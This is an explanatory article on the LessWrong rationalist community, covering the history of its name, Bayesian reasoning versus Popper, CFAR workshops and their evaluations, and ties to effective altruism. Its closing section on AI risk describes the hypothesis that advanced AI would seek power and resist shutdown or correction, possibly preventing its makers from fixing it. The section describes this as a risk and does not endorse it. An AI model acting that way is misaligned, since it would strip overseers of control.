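# "Rationalist": the LessWrong community's name, its history and its role in the debate over AI risk

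## What does "rationalist" mean here, and where did the name come from?

In debates about AI risk, a rationalist is a member of the community that formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky is an American writer with no formal training in AI who co-founded a small AI research institute in 2000. *Rationality community*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, describes members as sharing an interest in cognitive bias, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) and Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities that evidence raises or lowers. The word is centuries older than the community, and philosophers use it for a view that most members reject.

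### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first post to 20 November. Three days later, a blog post titled *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) announced the launch and placed the new blog under Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It listed Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the contributors. Hanson introduced the project with the question "How can we better believe what is true?" He thought gathering information was not enough, because people tend to be overconfident and to think wishfully, and also tend to believe they have already corrected for both.

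Yudkowsky became the blog's most prolific writer. He wrote his essays there between 2006 and 2009, partly because he thought people needed to think more clearly to reason about AI. They are now called the Sequences because he grouped them by theme to be read in a set order, and they later came out as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. A readership formed in the comments below the essays. *Rat Traps*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk on rationalist writing as a genre, follows the common account and traces the genre to the comments section of Overcoming Bias.

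LessWrong was the second site to host these essays. Accounts of its founding differ by a few weeks because it opened in stages. The domain registration dates from 10 December 2008. A test version went live on 26 February 2009, when visitors could create accounts and comment but only administrators could post, and general posting opened on 5 March. LessWrong's original About page dates the founding to February, while the EA Forum dates it to early March. Yudkowsky moved his old posts to the site as starting material, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. The About page described the site's purpose as "refining the art of human rationality".

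### Two definitions of rationality

Yudkowsky defined that art in March 2009, in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. In the wording of the later book, epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", and instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". He explained the first by comparing beliefs to a map of a territory. If your mental picture of a room includes a bookcase that isn't there, you will walk over to get a book and be disappointed. He sometimes called the second "winning", but added that a person's values may include other people's welfare, so winning need not come at anyone's expense.

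Both definitions need a standard, and Yudkowsky took his from mathematics. He judged beliefs by probability theory. Psychologists have found people who rate "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz", which must be a mistake because every accountant who plays jazz is also a person who plays jazz. The standard for actions is decision theory, which says to choose the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky called beliefs and decisions that meet these standards "Bayesian", after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman whose theorem gives the rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence.

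He also conceded that nobody can do this in full. The calculations are intractable for most real problems, and experts dispute the rules themselves in a few odd cases, such as Newcomb's problem, in which another agent has predicted your choice before you make it. The forum was devoted to the practical craft that no list of axioms supplies, that of catching one's own self-deception and working around known flaws.

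The connection between the two definitions is less obvious than the essay suggests. In the comments on LessWrong's later rerun of *The Martial Art of Rationality*, one of the first essays, one reader noticed an unstated thesis that the best way to reach your goals is to get your beliefs right first. Another replied that it is easy to imagine a society where people have to hold crazy ideas to get ahead. The second reader then offered a weaker version, that accuracy raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. This version is probably the defensible one, but it is an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the definitions.

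### How a skill became the name of a group

Yudkowsky published *The Martial Art of Rationality* on 22 November 2006, two days after the blog Overcoming Bias began. He compared reasoning to a martial art, arguing that just as anyone with a hand can learn to make a fist, anyone with a brain might learn to use it properly, because the training relies on abilities all people share. He asked why towns have martial arts schools but no schools of rationality, and suggested that skill in rationality is harder to check, whereas anyone can see whether a Tae Kwon Do student breaks a board.

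"Rationalist" is then a natural name for someone who practises the art of rationality. Yudkowsky used the word this way in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*, which LessWrong's rerun of the essay dates to 11 August 2007. The essay describes a mistake of his own. A stranger in a chatroom had said that a friend with chest pains called an ambulance, and that the paramedics dismissed the pains and left. Yudkowsky knew that ambulance crews routinely take such patients to hospital, but he explained the oddity away by trusting the paramedics. He then learned that the friend had made the story up. Explaining the oddity away, he wrote, was where he "fell down as a rationalist". The strength he means is the ability "to be more confused by fiction than by reality", and a person can have more or less of it on a given day.

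By early 2009, "rationalist" was also used to address readers. On 25 February, the day before the test version of LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky invited readers to tell their "rationalist origin story", and the post eventually received more than four hundred comments. It is unclear who first applied the word to the readers as a group. "Aspiring rationalist" was in use by 24 April 2009, when a user called badger started a discussion titled *What's in a name?* and asked what members should call themselves. Badger wrote that "rationalist" was already the most common answer, but that it might presume "we are something we are not". "Aspiring rationalist" avoided that presumption, badger wrote, but was awkward to say.

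Defenders of "rationalist" made two main arguments. The first was that few people would be confused by the name, because rationality is a standard term in economics and cognitive psychology. One user didn't mind if anyone determined to confuse the forum with Spinoza did so. The second was a comparison with "pianist", which describes someone who can play the piano, not just someone who approves of pianos. A user called Jack objected that philosophers use "rationalist" for an opponent of empiricism, while nearly everyone on the forum sided with the empiricists. Others disliked the word because it suggested someone who rationalizes, or invents reasons for what they already believe, and because it implied that everyone outside the group was irrational.

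None of the other proposed names did better. "Less Wrong reader" had the advantage of making no claims, and the user who argued for it feared that a catchier name would harden the line between members and outsiders and encourage tribal instincts. Paul Crowley, another regular, replied that the forum had a connected body of thought to offer and would eventually need a name for it. Someone proposed "Bayesian", but Yudkowsky objected that no human could live up to it ("Nothing made of quarks can be Bayesian") and that he would hate to spoil a good word if the group went wrong. Several people liked "Cartographer", a reference to the map and the territory, until they imagined telling a sceptical relative that they had joined a College of Cartographers that had nothing to do with maps.

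One user in that thread predicted that a major news outlet would write about the forum and repeat whatever name its members used, so small differences in tone would multiply over the years. This has held up, since writers outside the forum, including those at Asterisk, say "rationalist" without apology. Jack thought a vote would settle nothing, just as the French can't keep English words out of their language. If the group ever took up advocacy, he thought its opponents were as likely as not to choose its name. Otherwise, the name would most likely be whatever people kept using. He was half right, because no vote settled the matter and the name stuck through use, but it was the members' own name and not one chosen by their opponents.

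In June 2009, the post *My concerns about the term 'rationalist'* raised a more searching objection. It drew on an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who had argued that people reason badly about any subject that has become part of their identity. The poster wrote that once you call yourself an X, you tend to judge an idea by how well it matches your picture of an X instead of on its merits. If that is right, calling yourself a rationalist might make you less rational. The poster also thought the name was bad publicity. A long-time reader supported this in the comments, saying that every use of the word brought to mind Ayn Rand, the novelist of rational self-interest.

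One commenter replied that "rationalist" is an exception because it names only a procedure, updating on evidence. Christians and Communists have committed to conclusions about God or government, which they then defend, but a rationalist need not be an atheist or hold any other particular belief. If the procedure turned out to work badly, following it ought to reveal that.

Jack did not accept the exception. He argued that a belief about the right procedure is still a belief about the world, in this case about how human brains work, and that people can protect a procedure from challenge as easily as a conclusion. Someone who holds that truth comes from the Bible also has a procedure, and a self-justifying one. He added that the forum's members plainly did share conclusions, since an evangelical could in principle be a rationalist but few outspoken evangelicals were there. His opponent conceded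 that the word could easily become shorthand for "atheist male computer programmer using bayesian rules", but still held that a purely procedural label is less dangerous than one based on conclusions. I think most readers who see what happened to the word afterwards would agree that Jack had the better argument.

In January 2011 Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor, asked members to write "rationality" instead of "rationalism", because an "-ism" suggests a doctrine with believers. Members now largely say "rationality" or "the art of rationality", and "rationalism" is mostly an outsiders' term. But his suggestion did not settle what to call the people, and the meaning of "rationalist" continued to shift. In a 2020 forum thread, *Should we stop using the term rationalist*, one participant said the word had come to mean both a person who practises a method of seeking truth and a participant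 in "a particular social cluster". Under the first meaning, many scientists who have never heard of LessWrong would qualify, as would some who dislike it. The same participant believed that Yudkowsky had originally intended the first meaning, and found it unsurprising that the word came to refer to the people who gathered around his essays.

Some members wanted "aspiring" back as a guard against this. LessWrong's *Aspiring Rationalist* entry says the qualifier acknowledges how far all humans are from ideal reasoning. *“Aspiring Rationalist” Considered Harmful* argues against it, noting that guitarists do not call themselves aspiring guitarists and that nobody takes "guitarist" as a claim to be Jimi Hendrix. "Aspiring guitarist" also covers someone who daydreams about applause and never practises. A commenter objected that one can hear whether someone plays the guitar, but nearly everybody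 tries to think rationally now and then, so it is hard to say who would not count as a rationalist. In any case, "aspiring rationalist" is seven syllables long, and speakers shorten it to "rationalist".

People have kept proposing new names for the group. One poll, *What should rationalists call themselves*, included "rationalist" for those who preferred to keep the name. *Let’s Rename Ourselves The “Metacognitive Movement”* treats the best argument for keeping it as an objection to answer: the name has brand recognition, and the people members talk to probably now think of them before a seventeenth-century school of philosophy when they hear "rationalist movement".

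### Four meanings of the word

A philosophy student will still think of that school first. Philosophical rationalism is the view that reason can yield substantial knowledge without sense experience, and its standard representatives are Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz. Descartes, for example, began by doubting everything his senses told him, found that he could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking, and from there argued for the existence of God without relying on his senses. Empiricists such as Locke and Hume held instead that knowledge of the world has to come through experience.

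The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the word another meaning when he called his own position critical rationalism. He understood reason as a readiness to be criticised. Scientists put forward conjectures and try to refute them. A theory that survives has withstood its tests so far, but Popper held that no number of successful tests makes it more probable.

In ordinary British and American usage, a rationalist was for a long time a freethinker, someone who refused to accept religious claims on authority. The Rationalist Press Association, founded in London in 1899, published books in that spirit. Bertrand Russell, who wrote an essay called *Why I Am a Rationalist*, was a rationalist in this sense, as were the later skeptics' societies that investigate psychics and faith healers. Russell also said that people are not yet completely rational and presumably never will be. LessWrong's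 members later tried to express the same modesty by calling themselves "aspiring" rationalists.

LessWrong's rationalists are closest in temper to Russell's, since most of them are unbelievers who admire science. They differ in their mathematical standard and their idea of training. They share little with Descartes beyond the name. One participant in the 2020 discussion complained that English has no word for what they do, because "rationalism" suggests reasoning without looking at the world and "empiricism" suggests looking without reasoning. Still, they are closer to the empiricists than to the old rationalists, as a single calculation can show.

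### A Bayesian calculation, and where Popper would object

Yudkowsky had used the example in an online introduction to Bayes' theorem that predates the blog. Suppose that 1% of the people screened for a disease have it. The test comes out positive for 80% of those who have the disease and 9.6% of those who do not. How likely is it that someone who tests positive is ill?

Take 10,000 people. A hundred are ill, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who are well, about 950 test positive too. That makes roughly 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are correct, so the chance of illness is 80 in 1,030, or about 7.8%. As a formula, with H for "ill" and E for "positive":

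P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

= 0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

Many people guess about 80%, because they focus on the test and forget how rare the disease is. The 1% is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and the 7.8% is the posterior, the probability after it. The positive result makes illness nearly eight times as likely as before, but still unlikely, because the prior was so low. A second positive result would raise the probability to about 41%, if the two tests err independently.

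The three numbers used in the calculation came from observation, by counting the sick and checking the test. Only the rule for combining them came from reason, and nobody could learn anything about any patient from that rule alone, so an empiricist could accept every step.

The fit with empiricism is imperfect, because the calculation cannot start without a prior, and often there are no observed frequencies to base one on. Yudkowsky's answer is to favour simpler hypotheses before the evidence comes in, which he calls using "Occam priors", after the medieval maxim against multiplying entities. That preference looks like a small piece of the older rationalism. He is also willing to believe in things that no one could ever observe. He maintains that a galaxy still exists after the expansion of the universe has carried it permanently out of sight, because the theory that best explains what we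 do see implies that it does.

A Popperian would accept the arithmetic, since the disease has a real frequency in a real population and Bayes' theorem follows from the axioms of probability. They would object when rationalists treat a scientific theory the same way, as something whose probability rises with each favourable result. Popper argued that a universal law has a prior probability of zero because it covers infinitely many cases, and no evidence can raise that probability because zero times anything is zero. He also thought that science does not aim for probable theories. A bold theory is less probable than a safe one because it says more and can be wrong in more ways, and he thought scientists were right to prefer it.

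Popper later took this argument further with the philosopher David Miller in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983). Any hypothesis H is equivalent to the combination of two statements, "H or E" and "if E, then H". The evidence E logically guarantees the first. The second, they held, is what H adds beyond the evidence, and its probability always falls or stays the same. In the screening example, "if the result is positive, this person is ill" is false only for people who are well and test positive. They make up about 9.5% of the total, so before the test the statement has a probability of 90.5%. After a positive result, it is true only if the person is ill, so its probability falls to 7.8%. The probability of "ill or positive" rises from 10.5% to 100%. The whole rise in the probability of illness, from 1% to 7.8%, therefore comes from the part that the evidence entails,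 and on Popper and Miller's reading none of it is inductive.

The algebra is correct, and Bayesians have mostly disputed the interpretation. Richard Jeffrey, a leading philosopher of probability, denied that "if E, then H" isolates the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Bayesians can also decline to assign the zero prior, since the axioms don't require a law's probability to be zero. Yudkowsky goes further and claims that Popper's view is a special case of Bayesian reasoning. If a result is almost certain under a theory and fails to appear, Bayes' theorem cuts the theory's probability nearly to zero, which is refutation. If the result does appear, the theory's probability rises much less when rival theories predicted the same thing. In his chatroom essay, he similarly warns against a hypothesis that "forbids nothing".

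Popper and the Bayesians disagree about how to treat theories that have survived testing. An engineer building a bridge has to rely on one of them. Popper would recommend the best-tested theory, but he also insisted that a record of passed tests is no evidence of future performance. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why, in that case, anyone should rely on it. A Bayesian can answer that past success raises the probability that the theory will keep working. But that answer depends on a prior, and two careful people who start from different priors can reach very different conclusions from the same modest evidence.

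## How did a blog's readers become a community, and who belongs to it?

By 2011 readers of LessWrong were meeting in person in several cities. Yudkowsky visited the New York group that year and wrote its members a letter. He hoped they would "invent and test systematic methods for making people awesome", and he wrote that the more fun they had, the more people would want to join. He added that he had grasped how much the fun mattered only after seeing the group. The anonymous essay *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) quotes the letter as a statement of what the young movement was for. The letter combined a practical aim with a social one, and there is much better evidence that the group achieved the social aim.

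### A novel, shared houses and a winter ritual

Many newcomers found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction of nearly 700,000 words that Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In his version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry uses experiments to study magic. A quarter of the users in a 2013 LessWrong survey had found the site through the story.

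In the San Francisco Bay Area, many members moved into group houses, and some of these households were polyamorous. Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) describes this world and repeats journalist Tom Chivers's account of a group that settled restaurant bills with a weighted game of chance. In such a game, someone who ate $30 of a $100 meal might have a 30% chance of paying the whole bill. Over many dinners, each person pays about what they owe without the group having to split each bill.

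The community also has a holiday, Secular Solstice. Raymond Arnold, a member of the New York group, started it there in 2011 as an evening of songs and speeches for people without a religion. At the 2018 New York event that Burton attended, participants lit battery-operated candles, then put them out one by one to symbolise the end of superstitions. The room was supposed to end in complete darkness, but one candle stayed lit. The organisers asked everyone to think about the finality of death and the absence of God, and said the one source of hope was to support scientific work that might prolong life. Other cities took up the holiday. The Bay Area held its Solstice on 6 December 2025, and the organisers published a *Livestream for Bay Secular Solstice* for people who could not attend.

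### The Center for Applied Rationality

In 2006 Yudkowsky asked why towns have martial arts schools but no schools of rationality. Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch tried to build one in 2012, when they founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley as an offshoot of Yudkowsky's research institute. According to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020. It charged $3,900 for a standard workshop, where about 25 guests lived in one large house with the instructors, took classes in pairs and talked until late.

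CFAR's classes taught practical techniques and had less to do with Bayes' theorem than a reader of the Sequences might expect. Participants wrote "trigger-action plans", which tie an action to a specific cue, such as taking the stairs on seeing the lift door. To use the "inner simulator", they imagined that a plan had failed and noticed whether that surprised them. If it didn't, the plan needed work. In a "resolve cycle", they set a timer for five minutes and tried to solve a problem before it rang. In "double crux", two people who disagreed looked for a further claim that would change each person's mind if that person turned out to be wrong about it. CFAR told prospective participants that it would teach them "how to get your motivation where your arithmetic says it should be". Kuhn, a participant, wrote in his 2013 review, *cfar workshop*, that going was one of the best decisions he had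 made. Jennifer Kahn, who attended for the New York Times Magazine, found some of the techniques useful in changing her habits but disliked the jargon, the groupthink and the lack of privacy.

### Did the training work?

The first serious doubts about the value of LessWrong's techniques came from within the community. Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist who became its best-known writer after Yudkowsky, posted *Extreme Rationality* a month after the site opened. Alexander (2009) took for granted that ordinary good sense is useful, but questioned the benefit of the forum's additional techniques, the ones an intelligent person with a scientific education doesn't already have. Another member had asked readers to list the benefits they had gained, and only a handful replied, mostly with nothing very practical. Alexander himself had gained clarity of mind but could think of almost no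 other benefit.

He offered several explanations. People may lack the willpower to act on better decisions. Those who are foolish about politics are often shrewd about business, where mistakes have consequences for them. People can also be skilled without knowing the theory, since nobody becomes a good pool player by studying calculus. He guessed that the correlation between this extra rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. A correlation of 0.1 would account for about 1% of the variation in success (0.1² = 0.01). He thought dressing well might matter as much.

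One commenter answered with a list of predictable mistakes that training ought to prevent. For instance, people spend years qualifying for a job "to make more money" without looking up what it pays or how many applicants get it. This is a fair reply about what is possible, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a course can get people to look these things up, and CFAR ran one.

In the summer of 2012, CFAR randomised admission to its first camps, taking 15 applicants and following 17 others as controls. A year later, the trial found no visible gains in income, happiness or exercise. This was weak evidence of failure, because such a small trial could have detected only a very large effect on something like income. The trial did find gains in emotional stability and in self-efficacy, the sense that one can handle problems. But CFAR had asked many questions, and its staff warned that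 any result that only just reached statistical significance would probably be a fluke.

A bigger survey followed. Keys, in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, compared what CFAR's guests reported shortly before a workshop with what they reported about a year later. Of the 196 people who filled in the first questionnaire, 135 filled in the second. Keys, who worked for CFAR, gave the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differed to begin with:

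| Outcome | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | +0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 | yes |
| Happiness | +0.19 | yes |
| Self-efficacy | +0.16 | yes |
| Emotional stability | +0.13 | yes |
| Income | +0.05 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

A change as large as the top figure would move someone from the middle of the group to about its 67th percentile. Of the 24 measures, 13 improved significantly, when chance alone would produce about one. So these people had changed, or at least the way they described themselves had.

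It is much harder to say that the workshop caused the change, because this time there was no control group. People may sign up when their lives feel stuck, and many would have recovered anyway. Keys considered this possibility. Guests who answered later had not improved more than those who answered after about six months, which is evidence against slow natural growth but not against a quick rebound in the first few months. The two largest gains are also among the least trustworthy. Workshops teach people that they should plan for obstacles and use their emotions, and, as Keys pointed out, guests may have learned which answer sounds good.

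The survey provides the least evidence about what the community cared about most, which was having accurate beliefs. CFAR tested four reasoning errors, but the sample as a whole showed no significant sign of three of them, so there was nothing to improve. The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Half the participants were tested before the workshop, and 34% of them got it right. The other half were tested afterwards, and 43% did, a difference well within the range of chance. The best evidence for CFAR therefore concerns instrumental rationality, and mostly how people felt about their work. Nobody has shown that its workshops made anyone's beliefs more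 accurate.

Meanwhile, some of the psychology behind the project was proving unreliable. When Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences in the late 2000s, many psychologists still accepted a finding from the 1990s that reading words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida", made people walk more slowly. Results like this suggested that small cues steer people's behavior, and that someone who knew about the cues could regain control. Other laboratories then repeated many of the experiments and found no effect. Findings about errors in judging probability, such as the one about the accountant who plays jazz, have held up far better.

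The ideas that survived are more modest and much older than LessWrong. People favour their friends' ideas and dismiss strange ones for being strange, and they can catch themselves doing it. Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* suggests asking whether you would excuse a politician's scandal if they belonged to the other party. Many organisations around the community now hire with blind work tests, in which the marker doesn't know whose work it is. This takes the bias out of the procedure without relying on anyone's strength of mind to resist it, and it is probably the most convincing practical result of the whole enterprise.

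CFAR's workshops recruited people into a community. By 2014, alumni often said that the main benefit was one another's company. Salamon (2025), in *What’s going on at CFAR?*, puts friendship first among the things she likes about the workshops, and reports that many guests had not made a friend in the ten years or more since college. About 1,900 people attended a CFAR programme of four and a half days or longer, and some of them moved to the Bay Area afterwards.

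CFAR ran no standard workshops between 2022 and its *november 2025 workshop pilot program*. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another for the autumn of 2026. Salamon has criticized the old workshops, writing that she was frightened about AI the whole time and judged participants too much by whether they might work on AI safety or give money. In the comments on the 2025 announcement, a former employee who had worked at CFAR for three years warned people against attending because, he said, some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first. He gave no details, and thought more than 95% of participants had been unaffected. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first.

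### Dispersal and return

While CFAR was growing, activity on LessWrong, the forum that had produced it, was declining. According to the EA Forum, around 2013 Yudkowsky was giving his time mainly to fiction and Alexander moved most of his writing to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been. Members called the dispersed community the "diaspora", which implies that they met through LessWrong or its writers but not that they still gather on the site.

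Slate Star Codex became the busiest of the new places, and readers often mistook it for the community itself. Alexander wrote in *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* that only 13% of his commenters identified as rationalists in his survey, and that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented there. The comments section is therefore weak evidence of what rationalists believe. He called the blog a rationalist picnic, as opposed to a rationalist monastery. He replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021.

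In 2016–17 some members set out to revive LessWrong. They made a user called Vaniver "benevolent dictator for life", and he handed the work to Oliver Habryka. Habryka's team opened LessWrong 2.0 on new software in late 2017, and activity recovered. The team, which renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley that hosts the community's gatherings and sold the tickets for the 2025 Solstice.

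Because members were spread across so many places, they needed another way to say who belonged. Alexander proposed one in 2016, which LessWrong's wiki preserves. He considered the beliefs that might define the group and rejected each of them. Plenty of people outside the community care about being rational, many rationalists are not transhumanists, and nearly everyone accepts Bayesian statistics for some purposes. He then joked that rationalism is the belief that Yudkowsky is the rightful caliph. His serious point was that rationalists are a tribe. They had some things in common, found a flag to rally round and then developed a culture. On this account, people belong because of their friends and habits, and a member could disagree with Yudkowsky about nearly everything.

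### Adjacent, post- and "this part of Twitter"

If membership is social, it comes in degrees, and people have invented labels for those at the edges. Someone who is "rationalist-adjacent" has friends in the community or shares its interests but doesn't identify as a member. The label indicates whom a person is likely to know without committing them to any opinion. It is also useful for people who don't want to answer for the rest of the group.

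People who call themselves "postrationalists" imply that they have been through rationalism, or near it, and found it too narrow. The former members described in The New Atlantis had come to think that the community neglected beauty, ritual and meaning, and some had taken up meditation or Tarot. They had not necessarily given up on reason. In *a postrationalist syllabus*, eigenrobot describes the recurring theme as "broadening one's understanding of what rationality might mean" and recommends work on rituals that look irrational but may still be useful to the people who perform them. Yudkowsky thought postrationalists were "way too post to have a shared thesis".

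Postrationalists do have at least one argument that deserves an answer, which *Why I'm Not A Postrat* takes from the writer Sonya Mann. The argument is that true beliefs help you only when you act on them and would suffer for being wrong. On every other subject, you gain more by believing whatever your neighbours admire. Someone who wants to achieve their goals should therefore be accurate about some things and fashionable about the rest, so Yudkowsky's two kinds of rationality conflict. This seems right as a description of incentives, but it is hard to follow as advice because you would have to know in advance which facts you will one day need. A person who is used to believing what is convenient is badly placed to judge that.

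"TPOT" stands for "this part of Twitter". People often use it as another word for the postrationalists, but literally it means only a group of accounts that follow and reply to one another, so someone can be in it without ever having been a rationalist. Its members disclaim any doctrine and enjoy how vaguely the group is defined.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Effective altruism (EA), the group most often confused with the rationalists, uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It is not an offshoot of the rationalist community. The EA label describes what someone is trying to do, while "rationalist" describes how someone tries to think, so a person can be either without being the other. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets because the evidence for them is strong may never have heard of the Sequences. A rationalist may study forecasting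 for the pleasure of being right and give nothing to charity.

The rationalist and effective altruism (EA) communities have been close from the start. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, has described it as the coming together of three groups: the charity evaluator GiveWell, LessWrong, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. He also recalls his co-founder Toby Ord arguing with people on LessWrong about whether to concentrate on global health, and feeling that his own side was at least doing something. In Sydney around 2014, the local EA, LessWrong and transhumanist groups held events together mainly to get enough people. Invitations still go to both communities. The 2025 *bay area summer solstice*, for example, welcomed "everyone in the rationalist, secular, effective altruist, and adjacent communities".

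They also had financial ties. Salamon writes that between 2012 and 2020 most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, and that a good part of its workshop income came from effective altruists. These ties came into dispute in 2024, when Good Ventures, EA's largest funder, stopped supporting work connected with the rationalist community. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some effective altruists also wanted their movement to keep its distance from the rationalists, because they disliked the Berkeley scene or what they saw as its tolerance of racism and sexism.

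Others on the EA Forum feared that EA would lose good reasoning habits if it distanced itself from the rationalists. A conference organiser might turn down a talk on prediction markets because the subject sounds rationalist, and a funder might refuse a course on reasoning because explaining the distinction is too much trouble. Critics replied that nobody was proposing to reason less. One of them thought EA could learn critical thinking from the skeptics' societies and didn't need LessWrong. Someone pointed out to him that Galef had hosted the New York City Skeptics' podcast before she co-founded CFAR. After the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, some rationalists thought they were the ones who needed to distance themselves from EA.

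The critics were right that a person can want to reason well and still doubt that rationality training is a good use of charitable money, and CFAR's results make that doubt reasonable. But the worry about side effects, which didn't concern anyone's proposals, is harder to dismiss because organisers do choose speakers partly by association.

Reporters who treat rationalism and effective altruism as one movement miss this kind of distinction. The New Atlantis lists sending malaria nets to poor countries among the goals of "rationality culture", and illustrates disillusionment with that culture through former staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of them complained of an obsession with measurable success, such as the number of students recruited into approved careers. That is a serious criticism of how an EA organisation measured its work, but it isn't evidence about whether trigger-action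 plans help people or whether beliefs should come with probabilities attached. Similarly, a reader who learns that CFAR never showed an improvement in anyone's reasoning might wrongly come to doubt that the nets prevent malaria.

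## What part have rationalists played in the debate over AI risk?

Yudkowsky had been working on AI for six years when he began to blog about reasoning. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to bring about advanced AI sooner. But he came to fear that such a system might endanger everyone, and from 2005 the institute worked in Silicon Valley on how to make one safe. Most AI scientists ignored the problem, and the Sequences were partly meant to prepare readers for it. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

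### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that a system's capability and its goals can vary independently, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. A chess program's goal stays the same as it gets better at chess, and a far more capable system with the goal of making paperclips would be better at making paperclips. This shows only that an intelligent system could have a harmful or pointless goal. The danger arises if developers don't know how to give a system the goals they intend, which is the problem of AI alignment.

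Most goals also give a system reasons to gain power and resist change. Money and computers help with almost any task. A system will fail at its task if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent both even if nobody built in a wish to survive. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. The idea applies best to systems that pursue a goal over long periods with few limits, since a program that answers one question and stops has little use for power.

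The final claim is that there may be no second try. When a bridge falls, engineers usually learn from the failure and build the next one differently. But an AI system that can outwit its makers could stop them from correcting it after the first serious failure. Tests on weaker systems help only if stronger ones behave the same way once they no longer need to cooperate. In 2022 Yudkowsky described the problem as having to get alignment right on the "first critical try".

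Much of this depends on how suddenly AI capabilities grow. If they grow gradually, developers will see many partial failures and learn from them, and no system will be far ahead of the others.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated it again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it leaves humans behind within weeks or even hours. LessWrong's reference entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also lists a 2014 post by Hanson. MIRI offers the whole exchange as a 730-page ebook of the same name (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

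Yudkowsky's case rested on feedback. An AI that is good at designing AI can improve itself, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where everything depended on how many new neutrons each neutron released. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each unit of improvement makes k further units possible. If k is below 1, the total gain is

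1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.5 the original gain doubles, and with k = 0.9 it grows tenfold. At k = 1 or above the gain has no limit, so a small change in design could turn a process that levels off into one that keeps growing. Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution, which turned an ape's brain into a human one with fairly few changes, after which humans took over the planet.

Hanson also expected enormous change, but not from a single machine. He preferred to forecast from past patterns, and he saw two earlier jumps in economic growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Another jump of that size would make it double within weeks or months. Yet neither earlier jump let a small group take control of the world. Britain industrialised first and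 grew powerful, but other countries copied its machines and traded with it.

He thought AI would follow the same pattern because he saw intelligence as mostly content, thousands of separately discovered facts, tools and tricks. No team could rediscover all of these faster than the rest of the world combined. AI projects would do better to buy and sell parts, and the leader's advantage would shrink. Using tools to make better tools was not new either. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's laboratory had the mouse and hypertext, and it set out to use its own inventions to invent faster. It influenced the whole computer industry but never got far ahead of it.

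If machines did come to do most human work, Hanson thought it would most likely happen through brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software, then making copies. He expected wages to collapse and the economy to grow explosively, but with the copies competing with one another under something like existing law. He also thought Yudkowsky's view was itself dangerous, because people who expect the winner of a race to take everything will treat the race as total war.

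Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Neither man's forecast fits later events very well. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the leading systems came from training general-purpose networks on huge amounts of data, not from assembling separate tools. Yudkowsky has conceded that this approach "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he defended. But Hanson has been right so far on the main disagreement, since progress has come in visible steps over years and several companies are competing at a similar level. That could still change if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

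### What the community supplied

Rationalists contributed for years to the debate's public record, which anyone can check against events. They also spread terms such as "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The term started as forum slang, and executives now answer questions about their own P(doom).

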